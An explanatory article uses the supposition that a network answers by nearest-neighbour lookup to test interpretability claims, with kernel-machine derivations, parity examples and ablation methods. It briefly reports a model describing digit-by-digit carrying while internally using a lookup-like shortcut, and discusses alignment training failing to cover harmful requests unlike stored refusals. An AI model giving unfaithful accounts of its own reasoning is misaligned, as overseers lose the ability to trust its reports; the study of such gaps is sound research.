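# Is the network just looking things up? Nearest-neighbour lookup as a test of interpretability and of explanations for alignment

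## What is the nearest-neighbour thought experiment?

The nearest-neighbour thought experiment is a way of judging claims to understand a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. We suppose that the network answers each new input by finding the most similar examples from its training and copying or blending their answers. We then ask whether the methods researchers use to explain networks would have revealed this, and what it would mean for the extra training that developers rely on to make chatbots behave well.

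A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. The numbers the units produce for a given input are the network's *activations*. These change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The weights start at random values. During training, a program feeds in many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples come from a vast body of text, and the desired output is the next word or word fragment.

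Nobody writes down the procedure a network learns in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built. They point out that researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part at will, yet they typically do not know how the network does its task. The weights and activations "don't add up to an explanation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), and are little help in predicting how a model will respond to a new prompt. Interpretability is the field that tries to provide a simpler description of how the network gets from input to output.

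Developers usually train a language model a second time, on written examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as they intend. This is *alignment training*. Some of the resulting behaviour carries over to situations the examples never covered, and researchers disagree about why.

### How nearest-neighbour lookup works

Take a store of *n* examples, each an input *x*ᵢ with an answer *y*ᵢ, and a rule *ρ* that gives the distance between any two inputs. When a new input *x* arrives, the crudest procedure copies the answer of the closest stored example. A steadier one averages the answers of the *k* closest. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, also give a smooth version, in which every stored example counts, but counts for less the farther away it lies:

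$$\hat{y}(x)=\frac{w_1y_1+w_2y_2+\dots+w_ny_n}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n},\qquad w_i=K\big(\rho(x,x_i)/h\big)$$

The function *K*, called a kernel, turns the distance to each stored example into a similarity score *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Dividing by the sum of the scores makes the result a weighted average.

Suppose four weather stations stand along a road, at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 9, and someone wants the temperature at kilometre 3, where there is no station. With the common bell-shaped kernel *K*(*s*) = exp(−*s*²/2) and a bandwidth of one kilometre, the sum goes like this:

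| Station | Reading | Distance from km 3 | Similarity score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 10 °C | 3 km | 0.011 | 1% |
| km 2 | 12 °C | 1 km | 0.607 | 81% |
| km 5 | 18 °C | 2 km | 0.135 | 18% |
| km 9 | 24 °C | 6 km | almost 0 | 0% |

The blended answer is about 13.0 °C. Copying only the nearest station would give 12 °C, averaging the nearest two 15 °C, and averaging all four 16 °C. Doubling the bandwidth gives the distant stations more weight and raises the blend to 13.7 °C. Chen and Shah describe the choice as a trade-off, because noise in a single reading can spoil the answer when there are too few neighbours, while using too many brings in examples from places that have little to do with the query.

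A plain lookup table with the same four readings has no answer for kilometre 3, because it only covers the inputs on its list. Nearest-neighbour lookup does give an answer there. It also gives one at kilometre 300, where it copies 24 °C from the last station, however unreliable that is so far away. It can answer for unlisted inputs only because it uses a similarity measure. Comparing stations by altitude instead of by distance along the road could produce different neighbours and a different temperature. Language models respond sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't be plain lookup tables, but this doesn't rule out nearest-neighbour lookup.

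Words can't be averaged, so with text the lookup adds up the scores of the stored passages that continue with the same word. Suppose the new passage ends "the ship came into the", and the store holds three similar passages, two continuing with "harbour" (scores 0.6 and 0.3) and one with "night" (0.1). The lookup then gives "harbour" a 90% chance and "night" a 10% chance. A language model's output takes the same form, a probability for each possible next word.

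Chen and Shah trace nearest-neighbour lookup to the *Book of Optics* by the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen, who used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. His version could also decline to answer if no stored example was close enough. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given unlimited data, copying the nearest neighbour errs at most twice as often as the best possible method. Chen and Shah also cite evidence that the neural circuits of fruit flies do an approximate nearest-neighbour search when the fly responds to an odour. The supposition is worth taking seriously partly because such a simple procedure can work reasonably well.

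### The supposition

Suppose researchers learned for certain that a particular language model works by finding passages from its training data that are similar to its input and blending their continuations. (A network holds no literal list of passages, so its weights would have to encode them.) Would today's interpretability methods have revealed this beforehand? And what would researchers then believe about why the model's alignment training works?

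The thought experiment supposes that a model is a lookup procedure, without claiming that any real model is one. This is useful because the right explanation of any one answer would be easy to state: it would list the stored passages used and their scores. Chen and Shah count being able to inspect the neighbours behind a prediction among the attractions of nearest-neighbour methods. If an interpretability method missed such a mechanism, we could hardly excuse it by saying that the truth was too subtle to put into words, although the full store might well be too large for anyone to read.

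A researcher who doesn't know that this model works by nearest-neighbour lookup might find a unit whose activation rises whenever the text is French, and label it a French detector. The label would be accurate though incomplete, since the unit may well be part of the similarity score, where it brings French passages closer to a French query. But most people who read the label would picture a model that recognises the language and then applies what it has learned of French grammar. The finding is equally consistent with both explanations.

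Researchers have debated a real case much like this one. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a LessWrong dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), one participant questioned whether a well-known "French neuron" really detects French, suggesting that it might do something inexplicable that happens to occur only in French text. Another agreed that the neuron probably has a more nuanced role than detecting French, and took it mainly as a sign that the model has more structure than a random one would.

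Suppose developers carry out alignment training on a model using polite refusals to help with burglary, and afterwards it also refuses to help forge a prescription. One explanation, the *trait account*, is that training changed a general disposition of the model, something like a character, which also affects its behaviour in unrelated situations. If the model is instead looking things up, it need not have such a disposition. The prescription request was close enough to the stored refusals, and the model copied them. Both accounts explain this refusal, but they can differ about a request that is just as harmful and resembles no stored refusal. A model that relies on lookup may comply with that request, and a developer who had counted on its character would have no warning.

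The LessWrong post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* raises a related possibility, that the model looks up small pieces of computation instead of passages of text. Its author guesses that ordinary alignment training aligns most of these pieces one at a time. A commenter replied that such alignment would probably hold only in situations similar to training. Another objected that the post draws sweeping conclusions from a vague picture of the model. That warning also applies to the nearest-neighbour version, because almost any result can be explained by calling a passage "close enough" until someone specifies the similarity measure.

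### Plausible and faithful explanations

Whether a method would have revealed the lookup depends on what we require of an explanation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew the central distinction in 2020. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

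Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. On problems such as 36 + 59, part of the model's internal work resembled a lookup table, with a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other components calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup.

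Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must matter to the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The answer must depend on the steps, which rules out a story made up afterwards. The explanation must also be complete, meaning that it includes every important cause, and the carrying story fails this condition. The last condition, soundness, requires reasoning that is correct by the usual standards. This is hard to reconcile with the others, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to reproduce the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary.

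An explanation's plausibility is poor evidence that it is faithful to the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the answer was wrong. A tougher check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. If a method still gives the same explanation, the explanation cannot have been about what the network learned.

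An explanation must do more than reproduce the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer. The second standard is demanding, and it would apply to proponents of the lookup explanation as much as to anyone else. The bare statement "this model does nearest-neighbour lookup" contains no intermediate values, so we can't judge its explanatory faithfulness until someone specifies which layers compute the similarity scores and which blend the continuations.

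*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical criterion. An observer sees a model's answer, with and without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. This test is sensible for many purposes, but passing it does not show how the model produces its answers. An observer who believed that the lookup model "writes as a careful French speaker would" might predict its answers very well if the store held plenty of careful French.

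### Earlier machines with known insides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by lookup. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of a limited length, which is an astronomically large but finite number. A judge types a first remark, and the machine searches for a conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. The judge replies, the machine searches for a conversation that opens with all three lines, and so on. To the judge, it converses as well as a person. Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

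Block's machine is a lookup table. Its list contains everything a judge could type, so it needs no similarity measure, but no one could build a list that large. A nearest-neighbour machine needs a far smaller store. Block also tells his readers at the start what is inside his machine, so he doesn't need to ask whether an investigator who could look inside it would have worked that out.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording investigated that question using a real device in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers and game consoles and that engineers understand completely. They ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in a simulation of the chip, recorded the state of its transistors, and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists analyse brains. They also disabled transistors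 one at a time to see which games would still start. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. Each of these transistors was part of some small, general operation that happened to matter for that game, so it would be wrong to conclude that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but this revealed equally little about what those transistors were for. Their analyses found real patterns, such as signals tied to the chip's clock, but missed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

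A designed chip differs from a trained network, so methods that fail on the chip may succeed on the network. Still, the standard analyses failed even though Jonas and Kording could measure the chip exactly and intervene on it freely, two advantages that Ayonrinde and Jaburi list for interpretability.

Lucius Bushnaq applied the same device to neural networks in a comment on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. He described a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and the next thirty draw shapes from those numbers. Bushnaq guessed that if a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, were applied to the drawing half, the entries would be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on. Some people, he thought, would conclude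 that the network was working with a concept of each animal. But the drawing layers use the fifty numbers, not a concept of each animal. If someone set those numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the layers would draw one, even if no unicorn had appeared in training.

Bushnaq's network is more general than a compressed table of animals, but the tool makes it look like one. The nearest-neighbour case carries the opposite risk, because the model works from stored examples but its French detectors may make it look more general. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the animal network is a poor stand-in for a language model, which handles an enormous number of tasks but only about one at a time. A dictionary that had to cover all those tasks might not have room for a separate entry for every animal, and could end up with entries for furriness and size after all.

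## When does calling a network a lookup procedure say anything?

If we can choose any similarity measure, almost any network counts as a nearest-neighbour lookup. For example, a network might label photographs "cat" or "dog" and get all its training photographs right. We can call two photographs close if the network gives them the same label, and far apart otherwise. The nearest neighbours of a new photograph are then the training photographs that share its label, and copying their label always reproduces the network's output. This description fits the network however it works inside. We also can't use it to predict the network's output, because we have to run the network on the new photograph to find its neighbours.

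A lookup claim therefore needs some restriction on the similarity measure. One idea is to take the measure from the training process. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the output of any model trained by gradient descent is a sum with one contribution from each training example. He concluded that deep networks are roughly equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". If that conclusion follows, the thought experiment's supposition is true of every network, and nobody needs to check individual networks.

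### A sum over the training examples

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for an input *x*, which we take to be a single number, and let *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on be its weights. The *loss* *L* is the total error over the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and changes it faster the more the loss depends on it. If the steps are tiny, we can treat training as continuous in time:

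$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Now follow the output for one query *x* while the network trains on other inputs. This output changes only because the weights change, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}$$

The loss, in turn, depends on the weights only through the outputs for the training examples:

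$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}=\sum_i \ell'_i\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here *ℓ*′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the output for example *i* rises. If the loss is half the squared error, *ℓ*′ᵢ is simply *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ, the amount by which the network overshoots the right answer. Substituting both expressions and adding up over the weights first, we get

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i \ell'_i\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

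The function *K*ₜ, called the tangent kernel, is the similarity measure that training supplies. It is high when the weight changes that would raise the output for example *i* would also raise the output for the query. At each moment, every example that the network still gets wrong moves the query's output up or down, and moves it further the more similar the two are in this sense. Adding up the changes over the whole of training, from time 0 to time *T*, gives

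$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

So the trained network's output is the starting network's output plus a contribution from each example. (In alignment training, the starting network is the language model as it stood beforehand, and the sum runs over the alignment examples.)

Domingos then rewrote the sum to look like a *kernel machine*, an older method that scores the similarity between a query and each stored example, multiplies each score by a coefficient learned in training, and adds up the results. He defined the *path kernel* as the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training, then multiplied and divided each term by it:

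$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i a_i(x)\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i),\qquad a_i(x)=-\frac{\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}$$

The proof covers any differentiable model, including some that nobody would call a lookup. Suppose we fit a straight line, *f*(*x*) = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂*x*, to two of the weather stations from the earlier example, at kilometre 2 (12 °C) and kilometre 5 (18 °C), starting with both weights at zero. The output changes at rate 1 as *θ*₁ changes and at rate *x* as *θ*₂ changes, so the similarity between two places is 1 + *xx*′. Kilometre 3 therefore has a similarity of 7 to kilometre 2 and 16 to kilometre 5, although kilometre 5 is twice as far away. The trained line passes through both readings and predicts 14 °C at kilometre 3. Written as a sum over the two examples, that prediction is 12⅔ × 7 − 4⅔ × 16 = 14, where the multipliers are the errors accumulated during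 training. The multiplier for kilometre 5 is negative because, after a brief start, the half-trained line predicts too high a temperature there.

At kilometre 300 the same sum gives 608 °C, whereas copying or averaging the two readings could only give a value from 12 to 18 °C. Domingos's formula is correct for the line, but it is not nearest-neighbour lookup. Its similarity measure doesn't favour nearby examples, and the contributions can be negative and don't have to add up to an average.

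### Coefficients that depend on the query

An ordinary kernel machine fixes its coefficients before any query arrives, but in Domingos's formula the coefficient *a*ᵢ(*x*) varies with the query *x*, as he conceded in a remark after the proof. Suppose training has two equal halves, and the network undershoots the answer to one stored example by 1 in the first half and by 0.1 in the second. Query A has a tangent-kernel similarity to this example of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and query B has 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Both queries then have the same path-kernel similarity to the example, but the coefficient is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so the example counts ten times as much for A as for B.

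If the coefficients can vary like this, any function can be written as a sum over examples. For any function *f* and any kernel *K* that is never zero, we can set the first example's coefficient to *f*(*x*)/*K*(*x*, *x*₁) and every other coefficient to zero, and the sum equals *f*(*x*). Domingos's coefficients come from training, so they aren't arbitrary in this way, and his theorem correctly describes how each example moved the output. But we can't infer from the form of the equation that the finished network stores examples and retrieves them.

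Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, made the same objection and found the dependence on the query hard to interpret. They preferred to stop at the integral, before the multiplying and dividing. In their view, the derivation establishes that the rate of change of the output is exactly a kernel machine at each moment of training. The finished network is the accumulation of many such machines, each with its own similarity measure.

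Domingos also assumed infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed that assumption in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. For each step, they used the training examples' gradients at the start of the step, since those determine the weight update. They then averaged the query's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The network's output is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one per step, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input.

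To merge all these into one kernel machine with fixed coefficients, Bell and colleagues needed *ℓ*′ᵢ to stay constant throughout training. For a classifier, it does if we treat the last operation, which turns scores into log probabilities, as part of the network and not the loss. The derivative is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, however well the network is doing. This doesn't work with a squared-error loss. Even where it works, it only moves the variation from the coefficients into the similarity measure, which then depends on how well the network had already learned each example at each step.

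The resulting measure is hard to use as an explanation. To compute it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues saved the weights after every training step and evaluated the query's gradient at 200 points within each step. With only one point per step, as in earlier approximations, the sum no longer matched the network closely. On a simpler task, sorting points into three clusters, they found that the training examples' contributions to an answer did not follow ordinary distance, and that in most directions the similarity scores rose as the query moved away from the training data. They concluded that most of the contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. So the formula would not give us the short list of neighbours that made lookup attractive as an explanation.

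### When the similarity measure stays fixed

There is a special case in which the objection about coefficients disappears. If a network is extremely wide, meaning that each layer has a huge number of units, every weight needs to move only slightly for the network to fit its training data. The gradients then hardly change, and *K*ₜ keeps the value it had before training. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced this fixed version in 2018 as the *neural tangent kernel*. For a squared-error loss and starting outputs of zero, the fully trained network computes

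$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad a=K(X,X)^{-1}\,y$$

where *K*(*X*, *X*) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples and *y* is the list of their answers. *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (2025), a paper on a data-mining method, gives this formula together with the theorem behind it, which guarantees that a sufficiently wide trained network comes as close to it as we like. The straight line is a small instance, since its gradients never change. Its table of similarities has the rows (5, 11) and (11, 26), and solving for the readings 12 and 18 gives the coefficients 12⅔ and −4⅔ from before.

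This claim has real content because it implies that someone who knew the architecture, the starting weights and the training data could compute every answer without training the network. It can also be wrong about a given network, as Tong and Pehlevan (2025) showed in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. They trained small networks to judge whether two vectors were the same or different, using pairs drawn from a limited set of vectors, and tested them on vectors outside that set. One setting controlled how much the networks' activations changed during training. Networks whose activations barely changed, the case the fixed kernel describes, needed many more training vectors and did worse as the vectors got longer. According to the theory, the number they need grows at worst with the square of the vector's length. Networks whose activations changed a lot learned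 the task from a few vectors, and the length made little difference.

If a network learns sameness from a handful of vectors of any length, we have good reason to reject the claim that its similarity measure stayed fixed. We can't test a path kernel description this way, because the path kernel changes along with the network and so is compatible with the network either learning sameness or failing to.

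The same experiment also counts against Domingos's argument that his theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. He reasoned that gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture fixes in advance, namely the gradients. But the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. In Tong and Pehlevan's networks, the amount of this change determined whether the network learned the task from few examples.

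In networks of practical size, the kernel usually changes during training. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, cite evidence that the best networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by a wide margin. For the same reason, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) replaces the neural tangent kernel with one that tracks the weights throughout training, and uses it to bound the network's error on new data.

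Guo and colleagues recently proved versions of Domingos's formula for several training methods that developers use in practice. These methods compute each step from a small random batch of examples, and some add refinements such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. These versions of the formula give the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the step size. Guo and colleagues regard a network as a kind of memory that stores information about examples in its gradients and retrieves it by similarity. Adam's rescaling becomes part of the similarity measure, so two inputs can be closer under one training method than under another.

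In a second paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) worked out the largest part of what the original formula leaves out. For plain gradient descent, it is an extra sum over the examples, proportional to the step size, in which the curvature of the loss reweights the gradient similarity. Random batches add another term that combines curvature with sampling noise. The curvature is that of the loss over all the examples, so in this correction the similarity between a query and one stored example depends explicitly on the rest of the training set. Both papers assume smooth networks, which excludes those built from ReLU units, a common type whose response has a sharp corner.

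This work makes the formula more accurate and extends it to more networks. It is useful for studying how training data shape predictions. But it doesn't show whether a particular network works by lookup, because the formula holds for nearly every trained network and so can't distinguish one that has memorised French sentences from one that has learned French grammar.

### The parity example

The parity function is simple enough that we can check lookup on it completely. The input is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the answer is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of ones. We measure the distance between two strings by counting the positions in which they differ. The closest other strings to any query differ from it in one position, and changing one bit always changes the answer. For example, 101 is even, and its closest strings, 001, 111 and 100, are all odd. So if the store holds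 every string except the query, copying the nearest neighbour or taking a vote among the nearest *n* always gives the wrong answer, while guessing at random would be right half the time.

Adding the query itself to the store makes the lookup correct, but doing this for every query turns the store into a complete lookup table. Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020), in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, proved that the store must contain all 2ⁿ strings if the stored items are strings. Suppose the store includes some string *p*. Each string that differs from *p* in one bit needs the opposite answer, but *p* is only at distance 1 and gives the wrong one. Only an item at distance 0 is closer than *p*, so that string must be in the store too. The same argument applies to its neighbours, and so on until every string is stored.

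The result changes completely if the stored items need not be strings. Hajnal and colleagues placed *n* + 1 *anchors*, stored points with answers attached, along the diagonal of the cube whose corners are the strings. Number the anchors from 0 to *n*. Anchor *k* has every coordinate equal to *k*/*n*, and its answer is the parity of *k*. Take a string with *m* ones. Its squared Euclidean distance (the ordinary straight-line distance, squared) to anchor *k* is

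$$m\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)^2+(n-m)\Big(\frac{k}{n}\Big)^2=m-\frac{m^2}{n}+\frac{(k-m)^2}{n}$$

Only the last term depends on *k*, and it is smallest when *k* = *m*. The nearest anchor is always the one whose number matches the count of ones, so the lookup is always right. For *n* = 3 there are eight strings and four anchors, with these squared distances:

| Strings | Correct answer | Anchor (0, 0, 0), even | Anchor (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), odd | Anchor (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), even | Anchor (1, 1, 1), odd |
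|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | even | **0** | 1/3 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 100, 010, 001 | odd | 1 | **2/3** | 1 | 2 |
| 110, 101, 011 | even | 2 | 1 | **2/3** | 1 |
| 111 | odd | 3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | **0** |

The smallest number in each row (in bold) is in the column with the correct answer. For example, the sum for 110 and the third anchor is (⅓)² + (⅓)² + (⅔)² = 6/9 = 2/3.

Whether parity counts as a lookup task depends on which anchors are allowed. Lookup gets every new string wrong when it compares real strings bit by bit, but it is always right with four well-placed anchors. However, the anchors at ⅓ and ⅔ could not have been training strings, and finding the nearest anchor amounts to counting the ones. A network that had learned to count would fit this description perfectly, so calling it a lookup would be describing a counting procedure in unusual terms.

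We could also keep the real strings and change the similarity measure, so that two strings are close when they have nearly the same number of ones. If we leave the query out of the store, lookup gets six of the eight strings right. It fails only on 000 and 111, because no other string has the same number of ones as either of them. If we instead call two strings close when their counts are both odd or both even, lookup gets all eight right, but then the similarity measure does the whole task, as it did with the cats and dogs.

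### How many anchors a function needs

Parity is one case in a wider theory of how many stored points it takes to reproduce a given function. The theory shows when we can learn something about a network from the number of anchors.

The simplest kind of unit, or artificial neuron, outputs 1 if its weighted total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. As Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2024) recount in *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neurons*, this is a lookup with two anchors. The threshold divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, and we place one anchor on each side, directly opposite each other and equally far from the boundary. Conversely, any lookup with two anchors is such a neuron. We could therefore call any network of these neurons a network of lookups and learn nothing new about it.

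A small number of anchors can also be misleading, because a single anchor can hold a lot of information in the exact values of its coordinates. Kilic and colleagues consider checking whether two *n*-bit numbers are equal. Three anchors are enough if their coordinates can have more digits as *n* grows. With a fixed number of digits, the known construction uses 2*n* + 1 anchors.

Some functions do need too many anchors for lookup to be feasible, even when we can place the anchors anywhere. One such function takes two strings of *n* bits and outputs whether the number of positions where both have a one is odd. *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neural Circuits* (Kilic, Sima and Bruck, 2024) cites a proof that computing it by copying the answer of the nearest anchor takes at least 2^(*n*/2) anchors. For *n* = 100 that is more than a thousand trillion. A network of 201 threshold neurons can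 compute the function for strings of that length. The first 100 neurons detect the positions where both strings have a one, the next 100 check whether the count has reached 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the last combines their outputs. If a network of ordinary size computes this function correctly on every input, it can't be copying the answer of the nearest point, by Euclidean distance, from any feasible number of stored points. This conclusion depends on copying a single nearest neighbour. Hajnal and colleagues proved only a much weaker bound for the case where several anchors vote.

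*Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions* (Anthony, 2026) proves that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* bits needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹/*n*² freely placed anchors, however many neighbours vote. "Almost every" means that the share of exceptions approaches zero as *n* grows. For 30-bit strings, this bound is about 600,000 anchors, compared with about 1,100 from the earlier bound by Hajnal and colleagues. If the anchors must be real inputs, a random function needs close to half of all possible strings, or close to all of them.

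A random function has no pattern to exploit, so a lookup has to store much of it. When there is a pattern, requiring the anchors to be real inputs increases the number needed by more. If the answer depends only on the number of ones, *n* + 1 freely placed anchors are always enough, by the diagonal construction used for parity. Anthony showed that a typical function of this kind needs about 55% of all possible strings as anchors when the anchors must be strings themselves. For 30 bits, that means roughly 590 million anchors instead of 31. Placing the anchors freely lets us build the pattern into their positions instead of storing it case by case.

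These results concern short strings of bits and plain distances. Kilic and colleagues ask whether a set of anchors could one day replace a large language model, but their constructions go no further than two-layer networks. No one has a comparable count of anchors for a language model, where the choice of similarity measure would matter at least as much.

### What a lookup claim has to specify

The stored items should be real training examples. This requirement distinguishes copying from using the diagonal anchors, which reproduce parity by counting. It also connects the claim to the training data, and a developer wants to know about that connection. If a model refuses to help forge a prescription because it copies a stored refusal, we can ask which refusal it copied, but we can't trace an anchor that corresponds to no example. In intermediate cases, such as a network that stores averages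 of many similar examples, the claim can still be informative if it specifies which examples went into each average.

The similarity measure should be simpler than the network whose answers it explains. "Simpler" is vague, but we can often judge it by asking whether we could find the neighbours without running the trained network. Counting the bits that differ easily passes this test, and so does the neural tangent kernel, which we can compute before training begins. The path kernel fails because it uses the network's gradients at every stage of training. A measure taken from the network's own early layers is harder to judge. It may support the limited claim that the later layers retrieve and blend examples, but it doesn't explain how the early layers came to treat those examples as similar, which may be most of what the network does.

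The claim should also rule out some possible outcomes. Averaging stored temperatures can't give 608 °C, and lookup by bit-by-bit distance can't get the parity of a new string right. Whoever makes the claim has to choose the distance measure and the number of neighbours before seeing the results.

Suppose someone claims that a language model continues a text by finding the thousand training passages that share the most words with its last fifty words, and blending the words that follow them. A short program could find those passages without the model. If the model then gives a high probability to a word that follows none of them, the claim is false. If the claim is only that the model draws on "relevant" passages, no output could show that it is false.

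## How would one test that a network really works by lookup?

Two machines can give the same output for every input and still work differently. Suppose each machine labels a point (*x*₁, *x*₂) "red" or "blue". The lookup machine stores a red point *a* = (2, 0) and a blue point *b* = (0, 0), and copies the colour of the closer one. The threshold machine stores no points and outputs "red" whenever *x*₁ is greater than 1.

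The lookup machine answers "red" when the squared distance to *a* is the smaller one:

$$(x_1-2)^2+x_2^2<x_1^2+x_2^2$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives *x*₁² − 4*x*₁ + 4. The squares on the two sides cancel, which leaves 4 < 4*x*₁, or *x*₁ > 1. That is exactly the threshold machine's rule. The same thing happens with any two stored points:

$$|x-a|^2<|x-b|^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2(a-b)\cdot x>|a|^2-|b|^2$$

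The right-hand form is the threshold neuron from the previous section, also called a *linear classifier*. Its boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the line segment between *a* and *b*. One can't tell from the outputs which points the lookup machine has stored, since a red point at (3, 5) and a blue one at (−1, 5) would produce the same boundary.

To tell the machines apart, we have to look inside them or interfere with them. For the query (1.5, 4), the lookup machine calculates squared distances of 16.25 to *a* and 18.25 to *b*, and answers "red". If we give only the second calculation a false coordinate, *x*₂ = 0, the squared distance to *b* drops to 2.25 and the answer changes to "blue". The second coordinate normally makes no difference only because both calculations use the same value. The threshold machine doesn't use the second coordinate at all, so it has no connection where we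 could produce this effect. Researchers call this intervention *path patching* because it changes what passes along only one connection.

The activations in a trained network aren't labelled as distances or anything else, so a lookup hypothesis has to specify which parts are involved. Suppose, for simplicity, that the language model that continues "the ship came into the" with "harbour" copies only the closest stored passage. The hypothesis might be that a *matching part* in the middle layers finds this passage, that its activations (the *match state*) encode which passage it found, and that a *copying part* in later layers turns the match state into the next word. We can test each of these claims.

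### Disabling parts and isolating them

The oldest test is *ablation*. We disable the parts that the hypothesis names and see whether performance suffers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a necessity score as the share of performance that disappears:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{\text{performance without the part}}{\text{performance of the whole network}}$$

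Suppose the model predicts the right word in 60% of our test passages, and in 15% after we disable the matching part. The necessity score is 1 − 15/60 = 75%. Damage anywhere might have the same effect, so we should also disable randomly chosen parts of the same size, as Barez and colleagues recommend. If the model is still right in 57% of passages after random damage, a score of only 5%, the matching part clearly matters. But a model that worked by grammatical rules could lose as much accuracy when we disabled the part that held the rules, so ablation shows that a part matters but not what it does, as with the *Donkey Kong* transistors.

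The result also depends on what we replace the missing activations with. Suppose an activation is always either 10 or 12, and a later layer subtracts 11 from it. Setting the activation to zero gives the later layer −11, a value it never receives in normal use, and the output may collapse even if the difference between 10 and 12 is irrelevant to the task. Setting it to its average, 11, also produces a value that never occurs. *Resampling* avoids this by inserting the activation from another, randomly chosen input, so the later layer receives an ordinary value that has nothing to do with the current input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety nonprofit, argues for resampling on these grounds. We usually want to test whether an activation carries relevant information about the input, not whether the network could do without the component.

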